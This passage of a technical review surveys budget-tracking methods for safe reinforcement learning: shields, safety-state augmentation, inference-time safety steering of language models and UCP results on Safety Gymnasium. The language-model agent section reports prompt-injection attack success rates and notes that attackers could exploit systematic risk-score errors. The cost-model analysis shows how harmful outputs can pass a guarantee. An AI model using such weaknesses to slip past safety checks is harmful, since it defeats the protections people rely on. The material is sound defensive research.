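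If β is exact, the best policy behind the shield is also the best policy under the original constraint. In practice, β is estimated iteratively and is slightly off. The estimate has to err on the high side, since an underestimate could let the agent take too much risk. Ordinary value iteration starting from zero approaches β from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also produces an upper bound. As this bound approaches the true β, the value of the best shielded policy approaches the constrained optimum, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. If the lowest achievable risk were exactly p, even a slight overestimate at the starting state would leave no permitted policy.

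The agent can reach the optimum because it can choose allowances and mixtures. In the three-step example with a 0.1 limit on the chance of overspending, the optimum is 7.1, which no fixed penalty could single out. With both z and q in the state, the agent goes fast at the first step. If that incurs no cost, it sets the allowance to 0 and can still expect 5 from the last two steps. If it does, the agent sets the allowance to 0.2 and goes fast again with probability 0.4. Going fast would earn 5 on average and going slow 2, so the mixture earns 3.2 on average. The total is 3 + ½·5 + ½·3.2 = 7.1.

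One of their tests combines a running total with the shield in this way. An agent manages a video buffer for 40 steps, and the probability that it chooses the fast download rate more than 20 times must be at most 0.001. Recording the number of fast choices increases the number of states from 21, one for each buffer level, to 462.

Across the tests, which also included grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and earned more reward than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. But the shield had a model of the dangers, while the other two methods had to discover them, so the comparison is weak evidence of which learns better. In Pac-Man, the shield's model left out the coins, which don't affect safety, but still had more than 100,000 states.

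### What each method must know

Forbidding actions gives stronger guarantees than a penalty only to the extent that someone already knows what the actions can do.

| Method | What it needs | Constraint | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | A measurement of cost at each step | Almost-sure, if the penalty is large enough | No guarantee |
| Learned barrier | Repeated trials of every action | Almost-sure | Limited expected number of unsafe actions |
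| Anytime method | All possible costs of each action | Limit at every step | No overspending if a zero-cost action is always available |
| Budget-conditioned safe set | Recorded transitions | Expected-cost | No trials, so no violations |
| Shield | Probabilities of all transitions that affect safety | Chance | Each episode within the risk limit |

The guarantees for the budget-conditioned safe set and the shield also assume that Q_C or β is not too low. An agent that has to estimate these quantities from its own trials has the same problem as the learned barrier: it cannot distinguish a safe action from an unsafe one that has not yet caused harm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest starting with a pessimistic estimate of the dangers and relaxing the shield as data accumulate, but they leave this to future work.

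## Applying the construction to language model output, from 2025

A large language model writes by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each addition has only one possible result, so, at least on the surface, nobody has to learn what an action does. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this process as an MDP in which the model is the policy. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety budget and applies the 2022 construction. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers a model while it writes, without changing the model's weights.

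### Text as a constrained decision process

The parts of the constrained MDP are as follows:

- The state is the prompt and the response so far.
- An action adds one token.
- The reward is zero until the response ends. A reward model then scores how helpful it is.
- The safety cost comes from a cost model, which scores harm and can also judge unfinished responses.
- The safety budget d limits the total cost of a response.

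Because the transitions are deterministic and known, a program can try a continuation, discard it and return to an earlier point, which a robot can't do. The only randomness comes from the language model's sampling. For a given prompt, the almost-sure problem is therefore to find the most helpful response whose total cost is within the budget.

That search is still hard, because with 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about a billion possible continuations of just two tokens. The safety cost is also harder to obtain. The simulator measured it in the navigation tasks of 2022, but here a learned model has to estimate it from the text.

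*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) instead uses random transitions to represent unfamiliar domains and adversarial interference. It too uses learned safety costs.

### The safety state and the search

Each response starts with a remaining budget of z = d, and each token updates it by the usual rule, z′ = (z − c)/γ. The response keeps its task reward if z stays above zero and otherwise receives −n. As in OmniSafe, spending exactly the budget counts as a violation.

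Choosing n is easier than in the earlier examples. When the search compares finished responses, each one is already either within the budget or over it, so n doesn't have to account for small probabilities of exceeding the budget. If −n is lower than the worst possible helpfulness score, every response within the budget ranks above every response over it.

InferenceGuard looks for a good response with a form of beam search, which extends several candidates in parallel. In the main experiments, it worked like this:

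1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the language model.
2. Score them and keep the best quarter.
3. Extend those in the same way, up to a limit of 128 tokens.
4. If no continuation in a round looks safe, sample once more, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions.

If the second attempt also fails, the search carries on with what it has.

Scoring an unfinished response requires predicting how it will end. Ji and colleagues train a critic for this, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters. Its inputs are z and the numbers the language model has already computed while processing the text, which keeps the critic small and fast. One output estimates the probability that the response will end within budget, and the other estimates its final reward. If the probability is above one half, the continuation's score is the estimated reward. Otherwise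 the score is −n.

A continuation with a 60 per cent chance of ending within budget and an estimated reward of 7 therefore beats one with a 90 per cent chance and an estimated reward of 5. The critic is also trained on the unsteered model's responses, so it predicts how that model would continue and may reject a beginning that could still have ended well with a more careful continuation. Keeping the two outputs separate lets a designer change n without retraining the critic.

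### The theorem and its conditions

Ji and colleagues extend the earlier theorems on finite and infinite penalties to a policy whose only inputs are the model's internal numbers and z. The conditions on the reward and the transitions are unchanged, and the compactness condition on actions holds because the vocabulary is finite.

Applying the construction to language model output also adds the condition that the model's internal numbers must determine the reward, the safety cost and the next internal state exactly as the full text does. The complete set of numbers, which includes entries for every token so far, plausibly meets this condition, but a small critic may not extract all the information in them.

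The method's strict rule z > 0 violates one of these conditions, upper semicontinuity, as it does in OmniSafe. A best response still exists here, because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many responses.

The sign of the cost could matter more, because the construction needs nonnegative costs. Ji and colleagues call this assumption natural for language models, but the average costs they report are often negative, around −2.9 for one of their two models, so their cost model evidently scores harmless text below zero. If the method subtracts those scores unchanged, harmless text adds to the budget. With no discounting and a budget of 10, twenty tokens at −1 each would raise z to 30, enough to allow a passage with three times the permitted harm. Setting negative scores to zero before updating z would prevent this.

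### Safety rates and rewards

The experiments used Alpaca, a model without safety training, and Beaver, a safety-trained model, each with 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 37,400 training examples and 3,400 test examples, many of them requests for harmful help. The safety budget was 10.

Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with four other ways of steering a model. Best-of-N writes N complete responses and picks one. Ordinary beam search does not make a second attempt. ARGS uses the reward model to choose each token, and RE-Control adjusts the model's internal activations. None of the four was designed for safety, so the researchers added a penalty of λ = 5 per unit of safety cost. They also tested best-of-N and beam search with the safety state instead of the penalty. The table gives results from the February 2025 version of the paper. The paper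 appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: within budget | Beaver: reward | Beaver: within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.15 | 29.5% | 5.83 | 75.9% |
| RE-Control, charge | 6.19 | 29.7% | 5.91 | 75.9% |
| ARGS, charge | 3.21 | 75.8% | 2.26 | 81.0% |
| Best-of-200, charge | 5.25 | 54.2% | 6.61 | 85.8% |
| Best-of-200, safety state | 7.51 | 60.1% | 9.01 | 97.8% |
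| Beam search, charge | 6.58 | 50.2% | 8.63 | 87.4% |
| Beam search, safety state | 8.29 | 58.9% | 10.31 | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 10.26 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 10.27 | 100% |

With the same search, replacing the charge with the safety state raised both the reward and the share of responses within budget on both models. The charge keeps pushing costs down after a response is within budget, which wastes reward. This comparison does not quite test the Lagrangian method, which would adjust λ until the constraint held. Here λ stayed fixed, except in one Best-of-500 run on Alpaca, where doubling it raised the share within budget from 52 to 54 per cent.

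Most of InferenceGuard's advantage over beam search with a safety state seems to come from the second attempt. On Alpaca, the share of responses within budget rose from 59 to 88 per cent with the second attempt, though reward fell somewhat. The critic added 3 points. InferenceGuard takes about 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds for the unsteered model.

Ji and colleagues had objected that Lagrangian methods generally need gradients from the language model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) return to using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce an expected-cost constraint, but they keep the language model frozen.

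*Safety Game* (2025) objects that methods like InferenceGuard often assume access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. The critic does need this access, but best-of-N with a safety state needs only finished responses and a cost model.

### What "almost surely safe" means

Ji and colleagues describe their responses as safe "with a probability approaching one". The theorem guarantees safety with probability one only for a policy that solves the augmented problem exactly, which a search over 128 samples does not do. On Alpaca, 9 per cent of responses exceeded the budget even with the critic.

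A program could easily close that gap by checking z at the end and replacing any response over budget with a fixed refusal. As long as the refusal itself was within budget, every response would be too, regardless of the language model or the quality of the search. The search would still affect how helpful the responses are, but the guarantee would depend on whether the cost model is right.

Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and measure safety. The 100 per cent for Beaver therefore means that the model that helped select the responses scored all of them as within budget. It does not measure how often people would find the responses harmful. A version of ARGS guided by the cost model kept 98.4 per cent of Beaver's responses within budget, even though its average reward was 0.01 and its sample answers are barely coherent.

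An error in the cost model passes straight through to the guarantee. Suppose it underestimates the harm of each token by up to ε. Without discounting, a response of T tokens that is within budget on paper can have a true cost of up to

d + T·ε

With a budget of 10, 128 tokens and an ε of only 0.1, that is 22.8, more than twice the limit.

Searching can make harmful output more likely, because each extra candidate is another chance for the cost model to be wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful, all 128 candidates comply, and the cost model wrongly passes each one with probability 1 per cent. If the errors are independent, at least one harmful candidate gets through 72 per cent of the time. The reward model may well score that candidate higher than a refusal, since it answers the question.

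*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also selects responses with a fixed penalty. It points out that taking more samples would eventually find the best response, as long as the language model could produce it, but may not if either the reward or the cost model has errors. The paper therefore also considers a softer selection rule.

Formal work on language models often assumes there is already a way to tell which responses are harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response, but it relies on a "safety oracle" to decide which responses are harmful, and notes that this is a standard assumption. The oracle can be another language model or a human moderator, and the bound is only as reliable as the oracle's judgments.

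### Is a running total the right measure of harm?

*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason, calls the safety state "elegant" but makes three objections to using it for text.

First, a cumulative budget penalises length. If every token has a small positive cost, a long and careful answer can run out of budget while a short one does not. At 0.1 per token, a budget of 10 allows 100 tokens of any kind. Ji and colleagues saw something similar with ARGS, which mostly gave very short answers to avoid breaking the constraint. *The Weakest Link* replaces the cumulative limit with a worst-case bound on each response. This seems closer to how people judge text, since a low total does not make one dangerous instruction acceptable.

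The text determines z, so z gives no extra information to a policy that reads the whole text. In practice, though, a network without z would have to reproduce the cost model's judgements internally, and it would still need the budget as an input if the budget varied.

The third concerns training. A fixed penalty does not show which token was at fault, so the model learns little from it. InferenceGuard largely avoids this problem because it does not train the language model.

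### Budgets for other decoders and agents

Some later methods keep a running budget but change what it measures. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) aims to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. Its budget limits the divergence between the next-token probabilities it uses and those of a second model that is treated as safe. The method can calculate this divergence exactly, without a learned harm score. Tokens on which the two models agree use little of the budget, which leaves more for later tokens. The total divergence over the whole response provably stays within the limit, so the protection depends on whether the second model is safe.

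*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state of a robot controlled by a frozen model that turns images and instructions into actions. The method evaluates a candidate action by whether the robot can still finish its task within the budget afterwards. The transitions are no longer simple, because the physical world responds unpredictably and the robot observes only part of it.

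Language model agents, which use tools such as email and databases, also act in a world they do not control. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent a single safety budget of 20 for a whole task. Before each step, the method samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action, scores them and computes a weighted average of the worst 5 per cent. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the method rejects the action and tries another. After about three rejections, it returns a fixed safe response and stops. The method bans actions, as a shield does, and does not change the reward.

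The check limits the risk of each step, not of the whole task. Even if the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes fits the budget, there can be up to a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it at that step. Over ten steps, the chance of exceeding it at least once could reach 40 per cent.

Length also matters under the scoring rules. If we leave out a further score from a language model, each low-risk read adds 0.4 to the total, so 50 harmless reads use up the budget. An irreversible action with critical risk and an external target adds about 47.5, which is more than the whole budget, so the method would block it at any point.

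In tests with four language models, attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded 45 per cent of the time, down from 77 per cent with no defence. Removing the budget check raised the rate to 86 per cent, but this does not show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit for each step, because without the check nothing blocks an action.

Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the risk scores. When they altered 10 per cent of the scores at random, the attack success rate rose only from 45.2 to 45.6 per cent, while performance without attacks fell from 63.6 to 59.4 per cent. Averaging over many samples cancels out much of the random error, but it would not correct scores that are consistently wrong for some kinds of text, which an attacker would look for.

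In another test, they report a false negative rate of 3.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 36.7 per cent, both lower than for rival defences. These figures match the rates of successful attacks and failed tasks, respectively, in their main results. By the same measure, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43 per cent, even though it never flags anything. The figures therefore measure the whole agent's performance, and the accuracy of the risk scores remains unknown.

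## Which objectives a running total can handle: theory and tests of 2025 and 2026

Each method so far came with its own argument that a policy needs only the current state and a running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of which goals this is enough for. The theory reveals a weakness in all-or-nothing goals, which seems to count against the 2022 construction. Moghimi and Ávila Pires then used the theory to design a constrained learning method that earned far more reward than the 2022 construction on most tasks in a standard benchmark.

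### Why stock can be enough

Write y for the stock. It starts at a value y₀ that the designer chooses, and each reward r changes it to

y′ = (y + r)/γ

If the only "reward" is minus the safety cost and y₀ is the budget d, the stock is the safety state z. Let G be the discounted total of all rewards still to come, so that G = r + γG′. Then

y + G = y + r + γG′ = γ · (y′ + G′)

and after t steps

yₜ + Gₜ = (y₀ + G₀)/γᵗ

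The designer cares about y₀ + G₀. For a safety budget this is d − C, the amount left at the end of the episode, which is negative if the agent has exceeded the budget. The identity means that the current stock plus the future total always equals y₀ + G₀ times a known positive factor. For example, with a budget of 10 and a discount of 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 4 and then a cost of 3 finishes with 10 − 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 3.3. After the first step its safety state is (10 − 4)/0.9 ≈ 6.67. Subtracting the future cost of 3 leaves about 3.67, which is 3.3/0.9.

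For most of the goals that Ávila Pires and colleagues consider, the agent maximises an expected utility, the average of f(y₀ + G₀) for some function f. If f(x) = x, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If f(x) = min(x, 0), the agent minimises its expected excess over the budget.

Unless f is a straight line, the average of G is not enough to calculate the average of f(y + G), so the planning method stores the whole probability distribution of G for each state and stock. At each step, it picks the action with the highest average of f(y + G).

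### The conditions

The identity helps only if the factor γᵗ does not change which outcomes the agent prefers. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this indifference to γ. For an expected utility, it requires

f(γx) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(0)

for some α above 0 and at most 1. The expected excess satisfies this with α = γ. A goal of finishing with more than 5 units to spare does not, because 5 units at the end correspond to 5/γᵗ units at step t, and the agent does not know t. The designer can get round this by starting the stock 5 units lower and asking for a total above zero.

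The condition also explains why Cordiano, He and De Schutter include the discount weight in the state, and why the penalties of Jiang and colleagues need the step number. Both methods discount the reward but not the penalty for exceeding the safety budget, so whether a risk is worth taking depends on how far the episode has progressed. The flat penalty of 2022 avoids this dependence because the agent discounts it along with the reward.

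A further condition is that a policy at least as good as another from every state and stock must remain at least as good when the start is random. Every expected utility meets this condition, but CVaR does not, so it needs the extra search for a starting threshold that Bäuerle and Ott introduced.

For episodes of limited length, these two conditions are enough. They are also necessary, because if either fails, there is a task in which choosing the best action step by step does worse than another policy. For endless discounted tasks, Ávila Pires and colleagues also assume that f is Lipschitz, meaning that f(x) changes by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in x. Under these conditions, policies that use only the state and the stock can get as close to the best possible score as policies that remember the whole episode. After n rounds of planning, the error is at most L·γⁿ times a constant.

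| Goal | f(x) | Limited length, no discounting | Limited length, discounting | Endless, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected total | x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest expected excess | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest expected squared distance from a target | −x² | Yes | Yes | Not proved |
| Highest chance of a total above a target | 1 if x > 0, else 0 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
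| Highest chance of beating a target by more than 5 | 1 if x > 5, else 0 | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

### Why all-or-nothing goals can fail

The failure in the fourth row can occur with only two actions. At each step, an agent can wait and receive no reward, or collect a reward of 1 and finish. Its stock starts at zero, and its goal is a discounted total above zero. Collecting at step t gives a total of γᵗ, which is above zero however late the agent collects. Waiting one more step and then collecting therefore scores the same as collecting now, so a method that compares actions one step at a time may choose to wait every time. The agent then never collects and scores 0 instead of 1.

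This can happen even if planning starts from the correct optimal distribution. An ordinary reward would break the tie, because a reward collected later is worth less. The value of the all-or-nothing goal jumps at a total of zero, but otherwise doesn't change as the total grows or shrinks.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite this result as a limitation of the 2022 construction, because an almost-sure constraint is also all-or-nothing. The objection is weaker than it looks, because with a finite penalty the 2022 problem is an ordinary discounted MDP with bounded rewards, so its optimal values are unique and any policy that is greedy for them is optimal. The 2022 experiments also used episodes of limited length, where all-or-nothing goals cause no difficulty.

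A safety budget also has a more favourable boundary than the goal in the example, because the rule C ≤ d allows a total cost exactly equal to d. Suppose d = 1, each step of waiting has a cost of 1 − γ, and stopping has no cost. The discounted total is then exactly 1 if the agent waits forever and less than 1 if it ever stops. If the total had to be strictly below 1, the agent could keep postponing the stop with no apparent loss at any step, and fail by never stopping. Under C ≤ d, waiting forever is also safe. In general, if the total stays at or below d however long the agent postpones stopping, it also stays there if the agent never stops.

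The theory does help with the rest of the objection, which concerns the exact problem with an infinite penalty. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider a goal that scores 1 if the total has zero probability of ever being negative, and 0 otherwise. Applied to d − C, this is the almost-sure constraint. It is not an expected utility, because an average falls gradually as the probability of overspending rises from zero, whereas this score drops from 1 to 0 at once. They prove that no reward with a finite average, defined on the state and stock, can reproduce such a goal. The theorem does not cover the infinite penalty, but it helps explain why the 2022 construction needed one.

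### Constraints and the rewards that express them

For constraints, Ávila Pires and colleagues propose minimising the expected excess. If some policy never overspends, the lowest possible excess is zero, and any policy that reaches zero satisfies the almost-sure constraint. If every policy has some chance of overspending, the method still finds the one with the smallest average excess, whereas an infinite penalty would rank them all equally. (For a total that has to stay below g, the paper gives the starting stock as g, but it should be −g.)

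Several limits can apply at once, with one stock for each and a weighted sum of the excesses. For instance, two stocks can keep a total between a lower and an upper limit. The designer can also add the task reward, giving

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + L · min(x₂, 0)

where x₁ is the total task reward and x₂ is d − C. This satisfies all the conditions, but L is again a fixed price.

They also show how to turn a suitable f into an ordinary reward on the augmented state:

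r̃ = α · f(y′) − f(y) + (1 − α) · f(0)

The learning algorithm then uses α as its discount factor. For the expected excess, α equals γ and f(0) is zero, so the reward becomes

r̃ = min(z − c, 0) − min(z, 0)

This is the excess-only penalty of Jiang and colleagues with L = 1, except that they divided it by γᵗ because they did not discount the cost. The division is unnecessary if reward and cost share a discount factor.

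In a small grid-world test, an agent had to finish quickly while keeping a second total above a limit. With the limit at −7, the best route took three steps. The trained agent averaged 3.4 steps when the weight on violations was 50, and 6.0 when it was 500. An optimal agent should behave almost identically at both weights. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the larger weight magnified errors in the predicted totals and made the agent overcautious, which is another reason to avoid oversized penalties.

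In the video game Pong, they trained one agent to reach whatever score its starting stock specified. The stock does not affect how the game responds, so every recorded step is valid for any stock, and they relabelled the recordings with random stocks during training. They could not reproduce their results without this relabelling. When they asked for discounted scores of −2, 0 and 2, the agent averaged −2.06, −0.23 and 1.90. When they asked for 4, it reached only 2.26, perhaps because training had included too few useful examples of such high scores.

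### Mixing too much with too little

Ávila Pires and colleagues left open how to combine their theory with constraints that stay separate from the objective. Moghimi and Ávila Pires take up this problem, starting with an example of what an average constraint allows. At each step, an agent can stay, which earns 1, or stop, which earns nothing and ends the episode. The agent should earn as much as possible without its discounted total exceeding 1.

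If the limit applies only to the average, the agent can stay with probability 1/(1 + γ) at every step, which makes its average total exactly 1. With a discount of 0.9, it stops at once and earns nothing in 47 per cent of episodes. It stays at least twice and exceeds the limit in 28 per cent, and earns exactly 1 in the remaining 25 per cent.

An agent that tracks what it has earned can stay once and then stop, for a total of 1 every time. Adding the running total to the state does not by itself make the agent do this, because both policies average 1 and are equally good under the average constraint. The constraint must also change, for example by requiring the expected excess to be zero, which allows only the policy that always totals 1.

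### A multiplier for each starting budget

Their method, called utility-constrained policies (UCP), maximises expected reward subject to

E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ 0

This is the almost-sure constraint in another form. The method does not reshape the reward. It brings back the Lagrange multiplier and works as follows:

1. Each training episode starts with a whole-number budget drawn at random between 0 and 30.
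2. The policy receives the original state and the remaining budget, which follows z′ = z − c without discounting.
3. Separate critics predict future reward and future cost. Each predicts 100 evenly spaced points of the distribution, so the method can estimate the average excess as well as the average cost.
4. The policy learns to maximise its expected future reward minus λ(d) times the expected excess of future cost over z.
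5. For each starting budget d, the multiplier λ(d) rises when recent episodes with that budget have an average excess above a small tolerance ε. Otherwise it falls.

With a tolerance of ε = 0, the multiplier could never fall, so an early increase that was too large would be permanent. In CarGoal1, a simulated driving task, lowering ε from one millionth to 0 cut the agent's reward at a budget of 0 from 26.2 to 13.3. Having many separate multipliers also helped. At a budget of 5, the reward was 30.1 with the full set of 31 multipliers and 0.1 with only four, spaced 10 units apart.

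Nobody has to choose a penalty size, but this brings back the adjustment during training that the 2022 construction had eliminated. The usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods also rely on a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and no policy can do that when the constraint is zero excess. As with the flat penalty, there may be no finite multiplier large enough to stop the agent from taking very small risks.

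### Are penalties in the reward a worse choice?

Moghimi and Ávila Pires reasonably object that an agent may learn little from a flat penalty, although overspending early still brings a larger penalty than overspending late.

They object to the whole-cost penalty of Jiang and colleagues because it has a sudden jump that a neural network must approximate. The version that penalizes only the excess has no jump.

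They also argue that if reward and penalty are merged into one signal, any change in the penalty makes the learned values wrong. With separate critics, the method can change λ and immediately recalculate the trade-off for the current policy. This advantage is temporary, because the new λ soon changes the policy, and both critics must then be updated to match it.

Finally, they call their approach more principled than designing the reward by hand. But the reward formula of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives an exact reward for the same excess if reward, cost and stock share a discount factor. For any fixed λ, the two approaches then pose the same problem. The reason to use separate critics is that they may make this problem easier to learn.

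### Results on Safety Gymnasium

The benchmark, Safety Gymnasium, is a successor to Safety Gym. It requires an average cost of at most 25 and ranks the methods that meet this limit by reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each method five times and tested each trained policy in 1,000 episodes. The other methods came from OmniSafe. The three competing methods in the table build on proximal policy optimisation. All methods in the table have a budget of 25, and each cell gives reward and then average cost.

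| Task | UCP | 2022 wrapper | Early termination | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 / 12.0 | 6.2 / 21.1 | 15.7 / 18.4 | 16.0 / 21.1 |
| PointButton1 | 13.4 / 15.7 | 0.8 / 26.4 | 10.6 / 24.4 | 4.5 / 23.2 |
| CarGoal1 | 33.3 / 11.0 | 9.6 / 22.6 | 18.7 / 18.4 | 14.8 / 22.6 |
| CarGoal2 | 12.5 / 17.2 | 0.6 / 20.4 | 6.6 / 25.3 | 1.5 / 28.9 |
| CarCircle1 | 22.6 / 8.1 | 13.5 / 13.2 | 14.4 / 8.6 | 18.4 / 22.8 |
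| CarPush1 | 11.3 / 9.4 | 0.4 / 16.1 | 0.5 / 6.3 | 0.4 / 24.5 |

UCP had the highest average reward in all 16 navigation tasks, although some margins were small. In PointCircle2, it earned 43.1, compared with 42.3 for the best rival. Results were closer in the six velocity tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. Rivals had slightly higher averages in two, and the 2022 wrapper was best in one, Hopper. For the velocity tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires picked UCP's best budget from four options after training, while the rivals had only the standard one.

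The wrapper's results are much worse than in 2022. Its average cost was above the budget in six of the 16 navigation tasks, which should not happen with an almost-sure constraint. Part of the reason may be that the hazards were in random places, whereas Sootla and colleagues had fixed the hazard so that a safe route always existed. OmniSafe's version of the wrapper also discounts the safety cost and converts the budget to match, so it enforces a different limit from the one the benchmark measures. With a stricter budget of 5, the wrapper's costs fell in every task but stayed above 5 in all the navigation tasks, and rewards mostly stayed the same or fell.

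Most of UCP's lead in reward seems to have little to do with the safety state. A version without it, trained with an ordinary expected-cost constraint, earned 36.7 in CarGoal1 at an average cost of 19.2. That is more reward than full UCP earned, and by the benchmark's standard this version is the better agent in this task. The best OmniSafe method earned 22.3 and exceeded the budget. Unlike the OmniSafe methods, the version without the safety state has UCP's more detailed critics and learns from ten steps of experience at a time.

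Average-cost methods also continue to improve. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the multiplier from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting it gradually. The formula adds the average cost to a second average cost that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, and it penalizes cost when the sum exceeds the budget. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would therefore begin at half the budget. On HASARD, a set of tasks with first-person images, the method earned a higher average reward than a human baseline in six of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within budget. The policy does not need the budget as an input, but the method does not limit the cost of single episodes.

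### What each part of the method contributes

Full UCP overspends less often than the plain version. The table compares variants of the method in CarGoal1, again with a budget of 25.

| Safety state | Constraint | Training budget | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Yes | Average cost | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
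| Yes | Average cost | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Yes | Excess | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Yes (full UCP) | Excess | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Adding the safety state alone did not reduce overspending. Changing the constraint made the largest difference. With a fixed training budget, it cut the share of episodes that exceeded the safety budget from 32.6 to 0.7 per cent, but it also reduced the reward by 18 per cent.

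Random training budgets restored about half of that reward but raised the share of episodes over budget from 0.7 to 9.4 per cent. The fixed-budget version is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to avoid exceeding the budget. The full method, however, needs only one training run to cover all budgets, and it did much better with tight ones. At a budget of 0, it earned a reward of 26.2 at an average cost of 1.5, while the version trained only for that budget earned 9.6 at a cost of 0.7.

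Random budgets made results worse under the average constraint. A likely reason is that the multiplier depends on the starting budget, but the policy receives only the remaining one. An agent with no budget left may have started with 0, where the multiplier is high, or with 25, where it is lower, and the policy's input is the same in both cases. This matters less under the excess constraint, because an agent with no budget left should avoid further costs either way. The results at a budget of 0 support this explanation. Costs are never negative, so the two constraints are identical there, yet the agent trained under the average constraint earned only 4.5 and had an average cost of 6.5.

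Replacing the undiscounted budget with a discounted one harmed results most in some velocity tasks. In Walker2d, with a budget of 25, the average cost rose from 26 to 274. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that the benchmark counts undiscounted cost and that discounting spreads the safety state over a wider range, which makes learning harder. The mismatch between the discounted budget and the undiscounted benchmark could alone explain very large costs, because an unspent discounted budget keeps growing.

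Even full UCP violates its formal constraint by a wide margin. In CarGoal1, its average excess was about 0.6, against a tolerance of one millionth. It exceeded the budget in between 0.2 and 20.5 per cent of episodes across the navigation tasks. In Ant, a velocity task, it did so in 39.5 per cent of episodes, though those episodes had an average cost of only 27.6. Moghimi and Ávila Pires do not report how often the OmniSafe methods exceeded the budget, so their tests do not show whether UCP does so less often than the 2022 wrapper.

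### Several budgets at once

The benchmark adds different kinds of harm into one total cost, which in CarGoal2 covers driving through hazards, touching vases and knocking vases into motion. In a further test, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each kind its own budget, critic and multiplier. For each episode, they drew each budget independently from the same 31 values. This allows 29,791 combinations in CarGoal2, but training took no more steps than before.

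| Budgets for hazards, touching and motion | Reward | Hazard cost | Touching cost | Motion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Raising the hazard or motion budget mostly raised the matching cost. The agent rarely touched vases anyway, so a larger budget for touching went unused. Raising the hazard and motion budgets together earned far more reward than raising either alone, probably because a direct route to the goal involves both.

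With three budgets of 15, the agent earned 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while with a single budget of 25 it earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. With separate budgets, it also earned more in CarButton2 (5.6 against 4.7) at a similar total cost, and about the same in CarPush2 at a lower total cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose which budgets to highlight after seeing the results, which favours the separate budgets. The agent also exceeded budgets of zero, as the average costs in the first row show.

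### The missing theory

Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge that they have no theoretical analysis of their method. They ask what guarantees hold when a method combines a multiplier with planning on the augmented state, and whether there is a principled reason to leave the stock undiscounted.

The theory of Ávila Pires and colleagues covers the problem for a fixed λ, since reward minus λ times the excess satisfies all its conditions. But it assumes that the stock and the future total use the same discount factor. UCP compares an undiscounted remaining budget with a discounted prediction of future cost, so the identity behind the theory no longer holds. For example, suppose an agent with 25 units left is heading for a cost of 30 in 500 steps. With the discount factor of 0.999 that UCP uses in the navigation tasks, the predicted cost is only 18, so the agent appears to be within its budget.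 The prediction rises toward 30 as the cost approaches, but by then the agent may be unable to avoid it.
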